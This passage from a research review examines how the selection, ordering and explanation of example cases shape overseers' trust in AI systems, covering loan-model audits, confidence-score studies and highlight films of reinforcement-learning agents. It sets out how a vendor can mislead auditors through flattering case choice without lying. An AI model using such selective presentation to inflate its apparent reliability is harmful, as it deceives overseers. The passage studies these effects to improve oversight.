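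If he drew it at random from the refusals, such a case had a probability of 1/2 under the strict rule and 1 under the lenient rule, so she should put the lenient rule at 67%. If he chose it to help her, she can infer more. Under the strict rule he could have shown her an old missed payment, which would have settled the question. A recent one would have left her only 1/3 confident in the strict rule, so with α at 1 he would favour the old case by three to one and show a recent one only a quarter of the time. That raises her confidence in the lenient rule to 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. If each allows for the other's reasoning again, her confidence rises to 86%, then 89%, and approaches certainty as they continue.

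These stronger conclusions are sound if the employee is honest and knows the rule. An auditor who applies one round of this reasoning gives the true rule a probability of 80%, averaged over both rules, compared with 67% after a random refusal. People seem to reason in roughly this way. Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments on different kinds of concept and found that it fitted people's behaviour well. In one kind of test, a teacher marks a few points as inside or outside a hidden rectangle, and the learner has to work out where the edges are. Learners draw stronger conclusions from points that a teacher has chosen.

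Now suppose the bank wants the auditor to believe the model follows the lenient rule, whether or not it does. The employee will show a recent missed payment either way, so seeing one gives the auditor no evidence about which rule the model follows.

| What the auditor assumes about the employee | Her confidence in the lenient rule | Her confidence in the strict rule, if that is the true one |
|---|---|---|
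| He wants to help her learn the rule | 80% | 20% |
| He drew a refusal at random | 67% | 33% |
| He wants her to believe in the lenient rule | 50% | 50% |

So trusting an employee with a stake in the outcome as a teacher is worse than plain selection neglect. Even moderate suspicion should change her conclusion. If she thinks he is as likely to be promoting the bank as helping her, she should be about 62% confident in the lenient rule, less than if he had drawn the case at random.

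The employee can mislead the auditor without lying. Suppose he shows her a real refusal with a faithful explanation. She is still misled because she believes he chose it to inform her. A vendor's demonstration can easily encourage that belief, since it often looks like a lesson. Selection neglect then leads her to overlook the cases nobody showed her, while trust in a teacher leads her to read too much into those she saw, and both errors push her judgment in the same direction.

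### First impressions and order

Whoever presents the cases usually also decides their order. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when people give too much weight to early information, and a recency effect when they give too much weight to late information. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of both effects among users of AI systems that explain their outputs. In one of these studies, Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system behave correctly at the start understood more accurately how it worked, but they also relied on it too much and made more mistakes when they had to decide for themselves. People who saw errors early underestimated the system's abilities.

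Errors can have lasting effects on trust even after a good start. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each shown with a confidence score. Participants decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10¢ on their decision, and then learned the result. The researchers invented the premises of the questions so that nobody could look up or remember the answers. In the control group, the system was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence scores were generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more like the first ten.

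Those five answers reduced the average bet to 5¢, compared with 7¢ in the control group. After the fortieth question, people who had seen the five errors still bet less on average (5.3¢) than the control group (6.8¢), although the two groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones (90% and 92%). The winnings of people who had seen the errors also grew more slowly afterwards, by 4.0¢ a question instead of 5.2¢. Five correct answers with very low confidence reduced bets less.

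A single confidently wrong answer lowered bets by about half a cent, a change that could have been due to chance. Three lowered them by 0.8¢ and five by 1.4¢, but seven or nine caused no larger immediate drop than five. When the system made confident errors only in mathematics, or only in trivia, people bet less on both subjects afterwards, and their bets fell more in the subject where the errors had occurred.

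The lasting caution was less clearly a mistake. Participants bet on their own verdict about each answer, so a smaller bet expressed doubt about whether the confidence score had helped them judge it, not a belief that the system was usually wrong. The five errors gave them good reason for that doubt. The score never went above 85% in the 45 questions that followed, so they could not learn whether the highest scores had become reliable.

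Pesenti and colleagues found much weaker effects when they varied order directly. Their participants looked at 40 blurred photographs, each containing a face and a box showing where a fictitious classifier had located it. The box served as the explanation for the classifier's decision that a face was present. Participants had six seconds to confirm or move the box. In the first experiment, with 359 people, the classifier placed 60% of the boxes correctly overall for everyone. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

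The order made almost no difference to how accurately people placed the boxes, and the three groups rated the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness nearly identically, between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7. A small primacy effect appeared on difficult photographs with a misplaced box, where the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the classifier's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. This extra caution did not show in their ratings, so researchers using only a questionnaire would have missed it.

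In a second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first session, the classifier was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group, and groups with a more accurate classifier agreed with it more often. The researchers then told everyone that they were updating the model, and gave all three groups an identical second session. In that session, agreement was almost the same across the groups (61% to 63%), and so were the trust ratings.

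In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, the control group never saw the five confident errors, so the result shows the effect of seeing such errors but not whether they would have done less harm if they had come at the end. The first face experiment is the better test of order itself, because it showed everyone the same photographs and the same number of errors and changed only when the errors came.

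The studies also differ in how much participants could check. Someone looking at a blurred photograph can usually see roughly where the face is, so they have little need to remember how the classifier did earlier. With an invented trivia question, a person can rely only on the confidence score and the system's record. The one order effect on agreement in the face experiments fits this explanation, since it appeared on the difficult photographs, where people could check least. Nourani and colleagues' participants also chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system's outputs, whereas those in the face experiments corrected every box they thought was wrong. An auditor reading the explanation for a refused loan can rarely tell whether the applicant would have repaid it, so her position is closer to that of participants in the betting game.

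Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. If so, a vendor could escape a bad first impression by announcing a new version, even if it was no better. Their experiment can't confirm that the announcement has this effect, because every participant heard about the update. A group that started the second session without being told might have behaved the same way.

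## Experiments with clear, ambiguous, confident and doubtful examples

People who can check an answer themselves can better judge an explanation of it, because they usually have some idea of what a sensible reason for that answer would be.

### Cases on which people agree

Leemann and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an auditor's situation. They showed 320 people a model's explanations for examples from a tabular dataset and an image dataset. Some examples were clear and others were ambiguous, meaning that human raters disagreed about the correct label. The explanations also varied in quality.

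Clear examples raised trust in plausible explanations but lowered trust in highly implausible ones by helping people recognize that something was wrong. Leemann and colleagues call the effect of ambiguity substantial, but it depended on whether people saw a table or images, so it may differ for a new kind of data.

Explaining a clear case could raise or lower an auditor's trust in the loan model. Any loan officer would refuse application H, from someone with a recent bankruptcy and no income. If the explanation cites the bankruptcy, the model's reasoning looks like the auditor's own. If it cites the applicant's first name, she knows that either the model or the explanation method is broken. An explanation of application E is harder to judge because loan officers disagree about the applicant's gap in employment. One that cites how long the applicant has lived at one address might be foolish,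 or it might reflect a pattern that the auditor doesn't know about.

A vendor could exploit this by showing clear cases when its explanations are plausible and contested ones when they are poor. Clear cases also help the auditor detect only explanations that look wrong. If the model refused application H because of the postcode, an explanation that cited the bankruptcy would be unfaithful but plausible, and the clear case would increase her trust in it.

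Part of the result fits the laboratory findings of Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) in *Human Learning about AI*. People treat an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy, and its successes on tasks that humans find difficult, as highly informative about its overall performance. An absurd explanation of an easy case would therefore count heavily against a system. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes a survey with a similar asymmetry. In nearly 19,000 examples of how people generalize from one answer to another, across 79 tasks, people changed their beliefs about a language model more after a wrong answer than after a right one.

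But the same habit should make people unimpressed by a sensible explanation of an easy case, and Leemann and colleagues found that such explanations raised trust. The two results are compatible if ambiguous cases differ from difficult ones. People can look up the answer to a difficult sum and be impressed when the machine gets it right, but a contested loan application has no agreed answer, so they can't tell whether the model got it right.

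### Confident and unconfident introductions

Ventura and colleagues varied the model's confidence instead of human agreement. Their 418 participants, all in the UK, evaluated an AI system for detecting melanoma in images of skin lesions. For each case they saw the image, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, and a reliability score that reflected how closely the case resembled the model's training data. A map showed which parts of the image had most influenced the prediction.

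Before the task, each participant received one of five introductions. These contained no examples, two confident predictions, two unconfident predictions, one of each, or one of each plus a warning about the model's limitations. The warning showed that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction.

Everyone then judged fifteen cases from one of five packages, which differed in how well the model performed. Participants used sliders to rate their trust in each prediction and its trustworthiness, and to estimate its accuracy. The first two ratings correlated so strongly (0.93) that the researchers combined them into one measure, on-task trust. After the fifteen cases, participants completed a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole. The 10% who best estimated the system's accuracy could earn a bonus of £1.50.

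The researchers' statistical models, before they add control variables such as a person's general tendency to trust, imply these averages out of 100:

| Introduction | Trust in the system as a whole | On-task trust | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 69 | 67 | 69 |
| Two confident predictions | 72 | 70 | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 74 | 71 | 73 |
| One of each | 76 | 71 | 72 |
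| One of each, plus limitations | 75 | 73 | 75 |

Confident and unconfident examples produced nearly the same ratings, with the unconfident examples about two points higher on all three measures. A vendor would therefore not have raised the ratings by choosing two confident predictions for this introduction.

The most consistent difference on the two case-by-case measures was between people who saw no examples and people who saw one example of each kind plus a warning about limitations. Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing limitations may help calibration, but the second group also saw examples and learned more about what the scores meant. The group that saw one of each kind without the warning is a better comparison. Its on-task trust was only two points lower than the warned group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

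Surprisingly, the warning was associated with higher trust. Higher trust can improve calibration by accident. If people's ratings start below the system's true performance, raising them all by a few points will bring them closer to it, even if nobody gets better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

### What the fifteen cases explain

The set of cases people saw appears to have affected the calibration of their on-task trust far more than the introduction did. The cases explained 30.6% of the variance in calibration, and the introduction explained a further 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues take this as evidence that the particular predictions people saw influenced them more than anything they learned beforehand. An overseer could easily conclude from these figures that the choice of cases is ten times as important as how a vendor introduces the system.

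The comparison isn't a fair one, because of how the study measures calibration:

calibration gap = a person's trust − a benchmark of the model's performance

Most of the benchmarks, such as accuracy on the fifteen cases, differ between packages, so the package can change the gap even if nobody's trust changes. The introduction can affect the gap only through trust.

Suppose the model is right on 9, 10, 11, 12 or 13 of the fifteen cases, depending on the package. The benchmarks are then 60%, 67%, 73%, 80% and 87%, with a variance of about 89. Suppose also that the package has no effect on trust, which has a standard deviation of 12 points, roughly as in the study. The variance of trust is then 144, so the package still accounts for 89/(89 + 144), or 38%, of the variance in the gap between trust and the benchmark.

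If only the size of the gap counts, not its direction, the share falls to about 9% when average trust is 70. But it rises back to 38% if the five benchmarks are spread evenly from 40% to 100%. One of the study's benchmarks is recall, the proportion of melanomas that the model catches. Recall could easily vary that much, because it depends only on the melanomas among the fifteen cases.

Ventura and colleagues also report how much of the variance in the ratings themselves is explained by the package and the introduction, so readers can check whether this happened.

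| Measure | Package: ratings | Package: calibration | Introduction: ratings | Introduction: calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system as a whole | 0.2% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| On-task trust | 6.4% | 30.6% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 33.1% | 5.0% | 3.1% |

In the first row, the package had almost no effect on how much people trusted the system as a whole, yet it explains an eighth of the variance in the calibration of that trust. Nearly all of this must come from the benchmark. The share of variance explained by the package was also well above average for exactly the four benchmarks that the researchers calculated from each package: accuracy, precision, recall and a combination of the last two.

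The jump from ratings to calibration suggests that participants missed differences in quality between the packages, although Ventura and colleagues interpret it as a sign that they noticed them. If participants had tracked quality perfectly, trust would have risen and fallen with the benchmark, the gap between the two would have been the same in every package, and the package would have explained none of the variance in calibration.

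It is fairer to compare the effects on the ratings. The package explains 6.4% of the variance in on-task trust and the introduction explains 5.4%. This difference is small, and the first figure is based on only five packages. The estimated standard deviation between packages is about three points out of 100. Participants never learned which predictions were correct, so even this small effect may reflect how decisive the scores looked rather than how often the model was right.

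These results do not show that the choice of cases is harmless. Every package followed the same design, which included wrong predictions, so no participant saw fifteen hand-picked successes. The study compared fairly similar samples that differed somewhat in quality. A sample that a vendor chose to flatter its system could have a much larger effect.

### Explanations for confident and uncertain outputs

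Ventura and colleagues always showed participants the model's scores next to its explanation. Zhang and colleagues separated the two in an older experiment. In the first part, 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age and occupation. They made their own prediction and then chose whether to use the model's instead. Each person judged 40 cases, eight from each of five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%.

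This selection rule made the model less accurate in the experiment than on ordinary test data. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 75% because the researchers had deliberately included many uncertain cases.

People who didn't see a confidence score switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw the score switched more often when it was above 80%. In the second part of the experiment, nine new participants saw a feature attribution instead of the score. The researchers had hoped that people would infer from an explanation without strong features that the model was unsure, but this group also switched about equally often at every level of confidence. Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

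The confidence score improved calibration but didn't make people's final predictions more accurate. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants, so someone who rightly distrusted an uncertain prediction had no better one to replace it with. An auditor reviewing contested loan applications may have the same problem.

The model's confidence also had a strong influence in a later, larger study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), in which 288 people approved or rejected eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw only the model's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. High confidence made people rely on the model more and reduced their mental effort. Feature attributions made them no more accurate than the other kinds of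 help. Counterfactuals were harder to understand, but they improved overall accuracy and increased reliance when the model was right.

The same researchers then combined data from 146 of these participants with data from 96 people who had screened job applicants. In this reanalysis, Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compare local feature attributions with explanations of the model's general rules. They first look at 1,066 decisions on which the model was right. Their coefficients imply the following rates of correct decisions:

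| Explanation | Model unsure | Model confident |
|---|---|---|
| General rules | 49% | 73% |
| Local feature attribution | 59% | 81% |

High model confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83, while a local explanation multiplied them by 1.46. The explanation's effect was about the same whether or not the model was confident. So when a vendor shows only confident cases, most of the benefit comes from the model's confidence rather than from the explanations.

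These figures can't show whether people became better at judging the model. When the model is right, a correct decision means accepting its answer, so people who accepted everything would score 100%. Testing their judgment requires looking at what they do when the model is wrong, and the reanalysis covers only the 133 decisions on which the model was both wrong and unsure. In these cases, local explanations appeared to reduce copying of the model's answer among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking and to increase it among those who do. This result is fragile because it only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.041) and the reported copying rates are inconsistent. The text gives rates between 11% and 28%, but the coefficients imply rates between 62% and 81% for the hiring task.

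Cases where the model is wrong but confident are more dangerous for an overseer, and the reanalysis doesn't cover them. Cau and Spano mention an earlier study that did, in which people judged stock-market predictions. When the model was confident and wrong, people overrelied on it more often when the explanation was a set of similar examples than when it was a feature attribution or a rule.

### Answers that people can hardly check

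Explanations can also increase reliance on a system with no ability. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, told 162 participants they were helping a labelling system called SAL3 to classify data. The tasks were to predict whether someone had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day in a place in Australia, or whether a water source was safe to drink. SAL3 actually ignored the data and classified at random.

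The researchers drew 100 cases at random from each dataset, generated predictions and explanations for them, and then picked four by hand. They avoided clear-cut cases, such as those with extreme values that pointed to the right answer, and made sure that SAL3 was right half the time. Each participant judged eight cases from two of the datasets. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw SAL3's prediction with or without an explanation, and then decided whether to change their answer.

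The explanations contained true statements that were unrelated to how SAL3 reached its prediction. One said that a woman had a low risk of stroke because 86% of people with similar values also had a low risk. If fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the prediction, the software left out the percentage and listed features that would supposedly have changed the result if their values had been different.

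Participants initially disagreed with SAL3 in 473 decisions. Those who saw an explanation had about twice the odds of switching to SAL3's answer (odds ratio 2.18). People who were not confident in their first answer switched about 87% of the time with an explanation and 71% without one, while the most confident switched about 14% and 10% of the time. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and more willing to say they trusted the system (odds ratio 2.68). They had a smaller effect on people's willingness to let the system label the rest of the data alone (odds ratio 1.98).

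The size of the effect on switching is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.04 to 4.56. The researchers also recruited through their own professional networks and a faculty newsletter, so the participants were not representative of the public. More fundamentally, everyone saw hard cases, so the experiment shows that irrelevant explanations can persuade people who can't check the answer, but not that the same explanations would have failed on clear cases.

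Sadeghi and colleagues cite indirect evidence that explanations of clear cases would have had less effect. In an earlier study by Bansal and others, participants said they mostly ignored the AI up to three times as often when judging the sentiment of a text, an easy task, as when answering questions from a law school admission test. Leemann and colleagues' finding suggests the same, but only for highly implausible explanations. SAL3's explanations sounded reasonable, and on a clear case where SAL3 was right, they might have raised trust even more.

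If SAL3 had declared a patient with every known risk factor to be safe, participants would probably have noticed the wrong prediction, however good the explanation sounded. By removing such clear cases, the researchers removed the easiest way to discover that the system was guessing. A vendor who chose only contested cases would also remove it, and could honestly describe those cases as the most challenging ones.

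### Why examples mattered in one experiment and not in the other

Leemann and colleagues found that the choice of examples could affect trust substantially, while Ventura and colleagues found no difference between confident and unconfident ones. The two experiments varied different things. People can judge a clear example for themselves, but a model's confidence about a skin lesion doesn't make the lesion easier for them to judge. Ventura and colleagues taught their participants a simple rule for spotting melanoma, covering features such as asymmetry and colour, but most laypeople would still be unable to tell whether a prediction was right. If clear examples work by letting people check an explanation, confident ones shouldn't be expected to have the same effect.

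The number of examples may also explain part of the difference. The introductions in the skin-lesion study contained at most two examples, and participants gave their ratings during and after fifteen further cases. Participants, including those in the "no examples" group, could also practise before the task by flipping through other predictions, which they did a median of 13 times.

Everyone in that study also learned how accurate the system was overall, which leaves less room for examples to change their view of it. Suppose an auditor starts with a uniform prior and counts two confident examples as two successes and two unconfident ones as two failures. In the table below, she judges eleven of the fifteen further cases to be correct, and she gives a stated accuracy of 80% as much weight as 50 cases of her own.

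| What else the auditor has to go on | Estimate after two confident examples | Estimate after two unconfident examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 25% |
| Fifteen further cases | 74% | 63% |
| The stated accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Both | 78% | 75% |

If she has no other information, the choice of examples changes her estimate by 50 points. If she also has the stated accuracy and the further cases, the change is only three points, which would be hard to detect among 418 people divided into five groups. The calculation also overstates the effect, since an unconfident prediction isn't necessarily wrong.

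Explanation quality is another possible cause. Leemann and colleagues found opposite effects for plausible and highly implausible explanations, so an experiment that mixed the two could find no average effect even if every participant reacted strongly. Ventura and colleagues used the same display for everyone and didn't deliberately vary the quality of the maps. Some participants may also not have studied the maps. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an online study of decision support, found that people often spent little time on the explanation.

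To find out which of these differences matters, researchers could vary whether people see two or fifteen examples, whether they are told the system's accuracy, and whether the explanations are plausible. They would need to include both cases that participants can check and cases that they can't. If examples matter mainly when people know little else about a system, telling them its accuracy should remove most of the effect. If examples matter because they let people test the explanations, people should still spot bad explanations in clear examples, since overall accuracy doesn't measure whether an explanation makes sense.

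## Experiments with highlights of an agent's behaviour

Every case so far has been a single decision, such as a refused loan or a diagnosis. A self-driving car or a game-playing program makes thousands of small decisions in a row, and each one affects the situation that comes next. Researchers call such a system an agent, its situation at a given moment a state, and its way of picking actions a policy. The agents in these experiments learned their policies by trial and error from numerical rewards, a method called reinforcement learning.

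An overseer learns little about an agent from a single state. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of watching a self-driving car for one second. Showing everything doesn't work well either, because the car may spend an hour stuck in traffic and a bored viewer may miss the moments that matter. Amir and Amir therefore make a short film of clips, each showing a chosen moment with some context before and after it, much like the videos sports scouts compile of a player's games. They also want the film to include failures, which scouts often leave out. Each clip is a case, and the program that picks the clips applies a selection rule.

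### Scoring the importance of a moment

The best-known rules look for moments when the choice of action matters. They use the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Amir and Amir define the importance of a state as the gap between the best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one. They call a state critical if

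max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where the average covers all available actions and t is a threshold that the researchers set. The left side is the reward the agent would expect to lose by acting at random. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, use the gap between the best and second-best actions. The table compares the three rules on invented values for a car with four possible actions.

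| Situation | Q-values | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road | Brake 100, swerve 20, keep going 0, speed up 0 | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Empty road beside a cliff | Keep going 100, slow down 98, speed up 97, steer off the cliff 0 | 100 | 26 | 2 |
| Fallen tree with room on both sides | Pass left 100, pass right 99, keep going 0, speed up 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

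The first rule scores all three situations equally, although almost any sensible action will do on the empty road. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when there are many actions, because an agent will never consider the worst one. Huber and colleagues ran into this problem because their agents had nine joystick actions and had hardly tried some of them, so the lowest Q-values could be arbitrary. They used the gap between the top two actions instead, but that rule would miss the fallen tree. The gap can be tiny even when a great deal is at stake, since "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect.

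All three rules depend on the agent's estimates. If a car hasn't learned that red lights matter, its Q-values at a red light will be close together, and the film will leave red lights out. Amir and Amir list this as a limitation. Huang and colleagues hope that overseers can make use of it, by noticing that the film contains no red lights and declining to use the car. But in the experiments on lawsuits and number games, people often failed to notice what was missing.

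### Choosing the better Pacman player

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important moments, replacing the lowest-scoring one whenever a new moment scores higher. Each clip covers 40 consecutive states, including ten after the chosen moment, and a minimum gap between chosen moments prevents overlap. Because the highest-scoring moments may look alike, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment only with the most similar one already in the summary, so a less important moment can stay if it differs from the rest.

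Amir and Amir tested the films with three agents that play Ms. Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The agents had practised for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. The films contained highlights, random clips, or the first clips of the agent's play. Forty people watched pairs of films with the score hidden and chose which agent should play for them, earning ten cents for each correct choice.

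People's odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with highlights as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with first clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with highlights as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the more diverse highlights.

The first clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game, since viewers often described its play as risky. Anyone who watches a new system from the start until they run out of time relies on the same kind of sample.

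In the second experiment, people were no more confident with highlights than with random clips, although they chose better. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short film is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. Brenner and colleagues found similar misplaced confidence in people who read only one side.

Huber and colleagues found a similar result with neural-network agents. They recruited 134 people and trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One earned points in the usual way, one earned them only for eating power pellets, and one received a large penalty when a ghost caught it. People who saw five diverse highlights of each agent picked the better player in an average of 2.1 out of three comparisons. Those who saw five random clips averaged 1.63, little better than the 1.5 expected from guessing.

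Some participants also saw a saliency map, a feature attribution that marks the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's action. The maps did not significantly help people pick the better player or name the objects that mattered to each agent. The way clips were selected had a large effect on how well people named the objects. Without maps, people scored 2.5 with highlights and 1.5 with random clips. With maps, they scored 2.55 and 0.73. The choice of moments thus mattered more than whether people also saw maps, although highlights had no significant advantage over random clips in helping people pick the better player when both groups had maps.

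Asking people to choose between two agents is a lenient test of a selection rule, because viewers can rank the agents correctly while misjudging how well each one plays. This can happen if, for example, the highlights make both agents look 15 points better than they are. Viewers can also get the ranking wrong. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act alike in the most important states, which makes their highlights look similar. It instead proposes summaries that focus on where the agents disagree.

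### Deciding when to take control

Huang and colleagues studied whether seeing critical states helps people decide when to step in. Their first experiment used the video game Pong and split 72 participants into six groups. Five groups saw hand-built sets of critical states. One set was correct, and each of the others had a single fault, such as a wrong action or a missing critical state. The sixth group learned only that the policy won 95% of the time.

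Seeing a wrong action clearly lowered people's trust, but a missing critical state did not detectably lower it, even though the omission implied that the policy would probably miss balls coming from above. People who saw sets with missing or unnecessary critical states tended to take control more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11), and each group had only about a dozen people. Almost half of those who saw the correct set still took control in critical situations that the policy could handle.

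The main study had 60 participants and used a driving simulator. The researchers trained one policy for 10,000 rounds and another for 3,000. To choose critical states, they recorded 10,000 moments of each policy's driving, sorted the most critical tenth into ten groups of similar moments, and took the most critical moment from each group. One set of participants saw these ten states for each policy, another saw random states, and a third watched a one-minute run. Everyone then rated the policies and said how likely they would be to take control in various traffic situations.

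Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Those who had seen random states rated the two policies alike. People who had seen critical states also tended to report more trust in the better policy, but the difference was not significant, and there was only weak evidence that the type of film affected trust (p = 0.1). A trust questionnaire alone could therefore have missed the benefit of showing critical states. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for measuring what people can do with an explanation, because ratings of confidence or understanding capture only their opinions.

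People were also less likely to take control from either policy after watching its critical states than after watching the other two kinds of film. Huang and colleagues count this as building trust. It also has a drawback with the worse policy, because an overseer who steps in less often may leave that policy to handle situations in which it fails.

The two policies were also closer in quality than their training suggests. The better one crashed once every 700 time steps and the worse one once every 640, which is only about 9% more often. Viewers who rated them alike after seeing random states were therefore nearly right about average performance. Huang and colleagues still call these viewers' trust incorrectly calibrated, because the worse policy failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle.

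The car's overseer needs to know about those situations, but the study doesn't show that critical states helped people recognize them. The main statistical test combined answers about seven situations, and the researchers name only two in which the worse policy fails and the better one doesn't. People may instead have become more wary of the worse policy in general.

### Best and worst moments in Frogger

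Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to judge how good each agent was, which is a harder test than choosing between two agents. Their agents played Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. The strongest agent reached level 4.6 on average. A second, called High-vision, could detect cars from far away, but this made it so cautious that it usually ran out of moves, and it averaged level 2.0. The third received such a large penalty in training for falling into the water that it never crossed the river or left level 1.

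The researchers compared eleven selection rules and analysed answers from 77 people. Each person watched films made using six of the rules, with all three agents shown side by side, and rated from 1 to 5 whether each agent could reach advanced levels. Most films had four clips of about five seconds. A "best" moment was one whose value, as assigned by the agent, was at least as high as that of any state that could come next, and a "worst" moment was the reverse. The table gives the distance between people's ratings and the levels the agents reached, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible mismatch.

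| Moments in the film | Strongest agent | High-vision agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Worst | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Half best, half worst | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Agent most certain what to do | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Agent least certain | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Half most certain, half least | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Most frequent | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Least frequent | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Half most frequent, half least | 0.31 | 0.71 |
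| One of each kind | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| One run from a worst moment to a best one | 0.40 | 0.91 |

Films of the best moments gave people the most accurate idea of the strongest agent but a very poor idea of the High-vision agent, which they probably overrated. Films of the worst moments gave the most accurate idea of the High-vision agent but led people to underrate the strongest one. A viewer who doesn't already know how good an agent is can't tell which film is more accurate.

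Mixing best and worst moments didn't solve the problem, as the error for the High-vision agent stayed above 0.7. Showing the most frequent moments gave the lowest combined error for the two agents. People who saw these moments also ranked all three agents by level almost exactly right, but ranked them badly by how much help they needed. When people judged each agent's need for help separately, their judgements were among the most accurate with half-and-half films based on certainty or frequency. The study had no random films, so we can't tell from it how they would have compared.

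The numbers in the table are Hellinger distances, which measure how little two distributions overlap. Sequeira and Gervasio rescaled the ratings and the game results to run from 0 to 1 and treated both as normal distributions. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the distance H is given by

H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The distance depends on how much the results and ratings vary as well as on the gap between their averages, so a distance of 0.95 doesn't mean that people were wrong by 95%. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 for the game results and 0.25 for people's ratings. The distance is then 0.95 if the averages differ by 0.8, and 0.72 if they differ by 0.4. Even if the averages are identical, the distance is 0.41, because people disagree with one another more than the agent's results vary.

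This explains why the agent that avoided water had a distance of 0.99 under every rule. That agent finished every game on level 1, so its results had no spread, and the formula then gives a distance of about 1 whatever people answer. The score therefore doesn't measure how well people judged this agent. Sequeira and Gervasio instead attribute the constant distance to behaviour so limited that no rule could bring out anything distinctive.

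People's confidence hardly varied with the selection rule, though it was highest for the single run and lowest for the film with one clip of each kind. The single run contained the fewest separate examples, and it left people with a very inaccurate idea of the High-vision agent's level.

The researchers told participants they were watching "players" and wanted them to believe the players were human. Viewers who knew they were judging software might generalize differently from the same clips, since Dreyfuss and Raux found that people draw strong conclusions when an AI fails at something humans find easy. Showing the three agents together may also have led people to judge each one against the others.

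### Rare failures and average performance

Random clips did poorly in the Pacman and driving studies, while videos of extreme moments misled people about the agent's overall ability in the Frogger study. Both results follow when the moments that distinguish a good agent from a bad one are rare. Suppose one clip in 50 contains a critical moment. A good driving policy makes an error in 10% of the clips with a critical moment, a poor one makes an error in 50% of them, and neither makes an error otherwise.

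| | Good policy | Poor policy |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate across all clips | 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that five random clips include an error | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that five critical clips include an error | 41% | 97% |

With five random clips, an overseer will most likely see no errors from either policy and have no reason to prefer one. Critical clips make the difference much easier to spot. But if she takes them for typical driving, she will think the poor policy errs half the time, when it errs in one clip out of 100. To correct this, she needs to know how rare critical moments are. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each state is to occur, and Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures on overall performance and a short description of what the highlights show. Showing her far more random clips instead would take more viewing time.

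### Films and written summaries since 2025

Recent studies have mostly varied the form of the summary rather than the rule for choosing moments, so they neither confirm nor overturn the Frogger result. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour.

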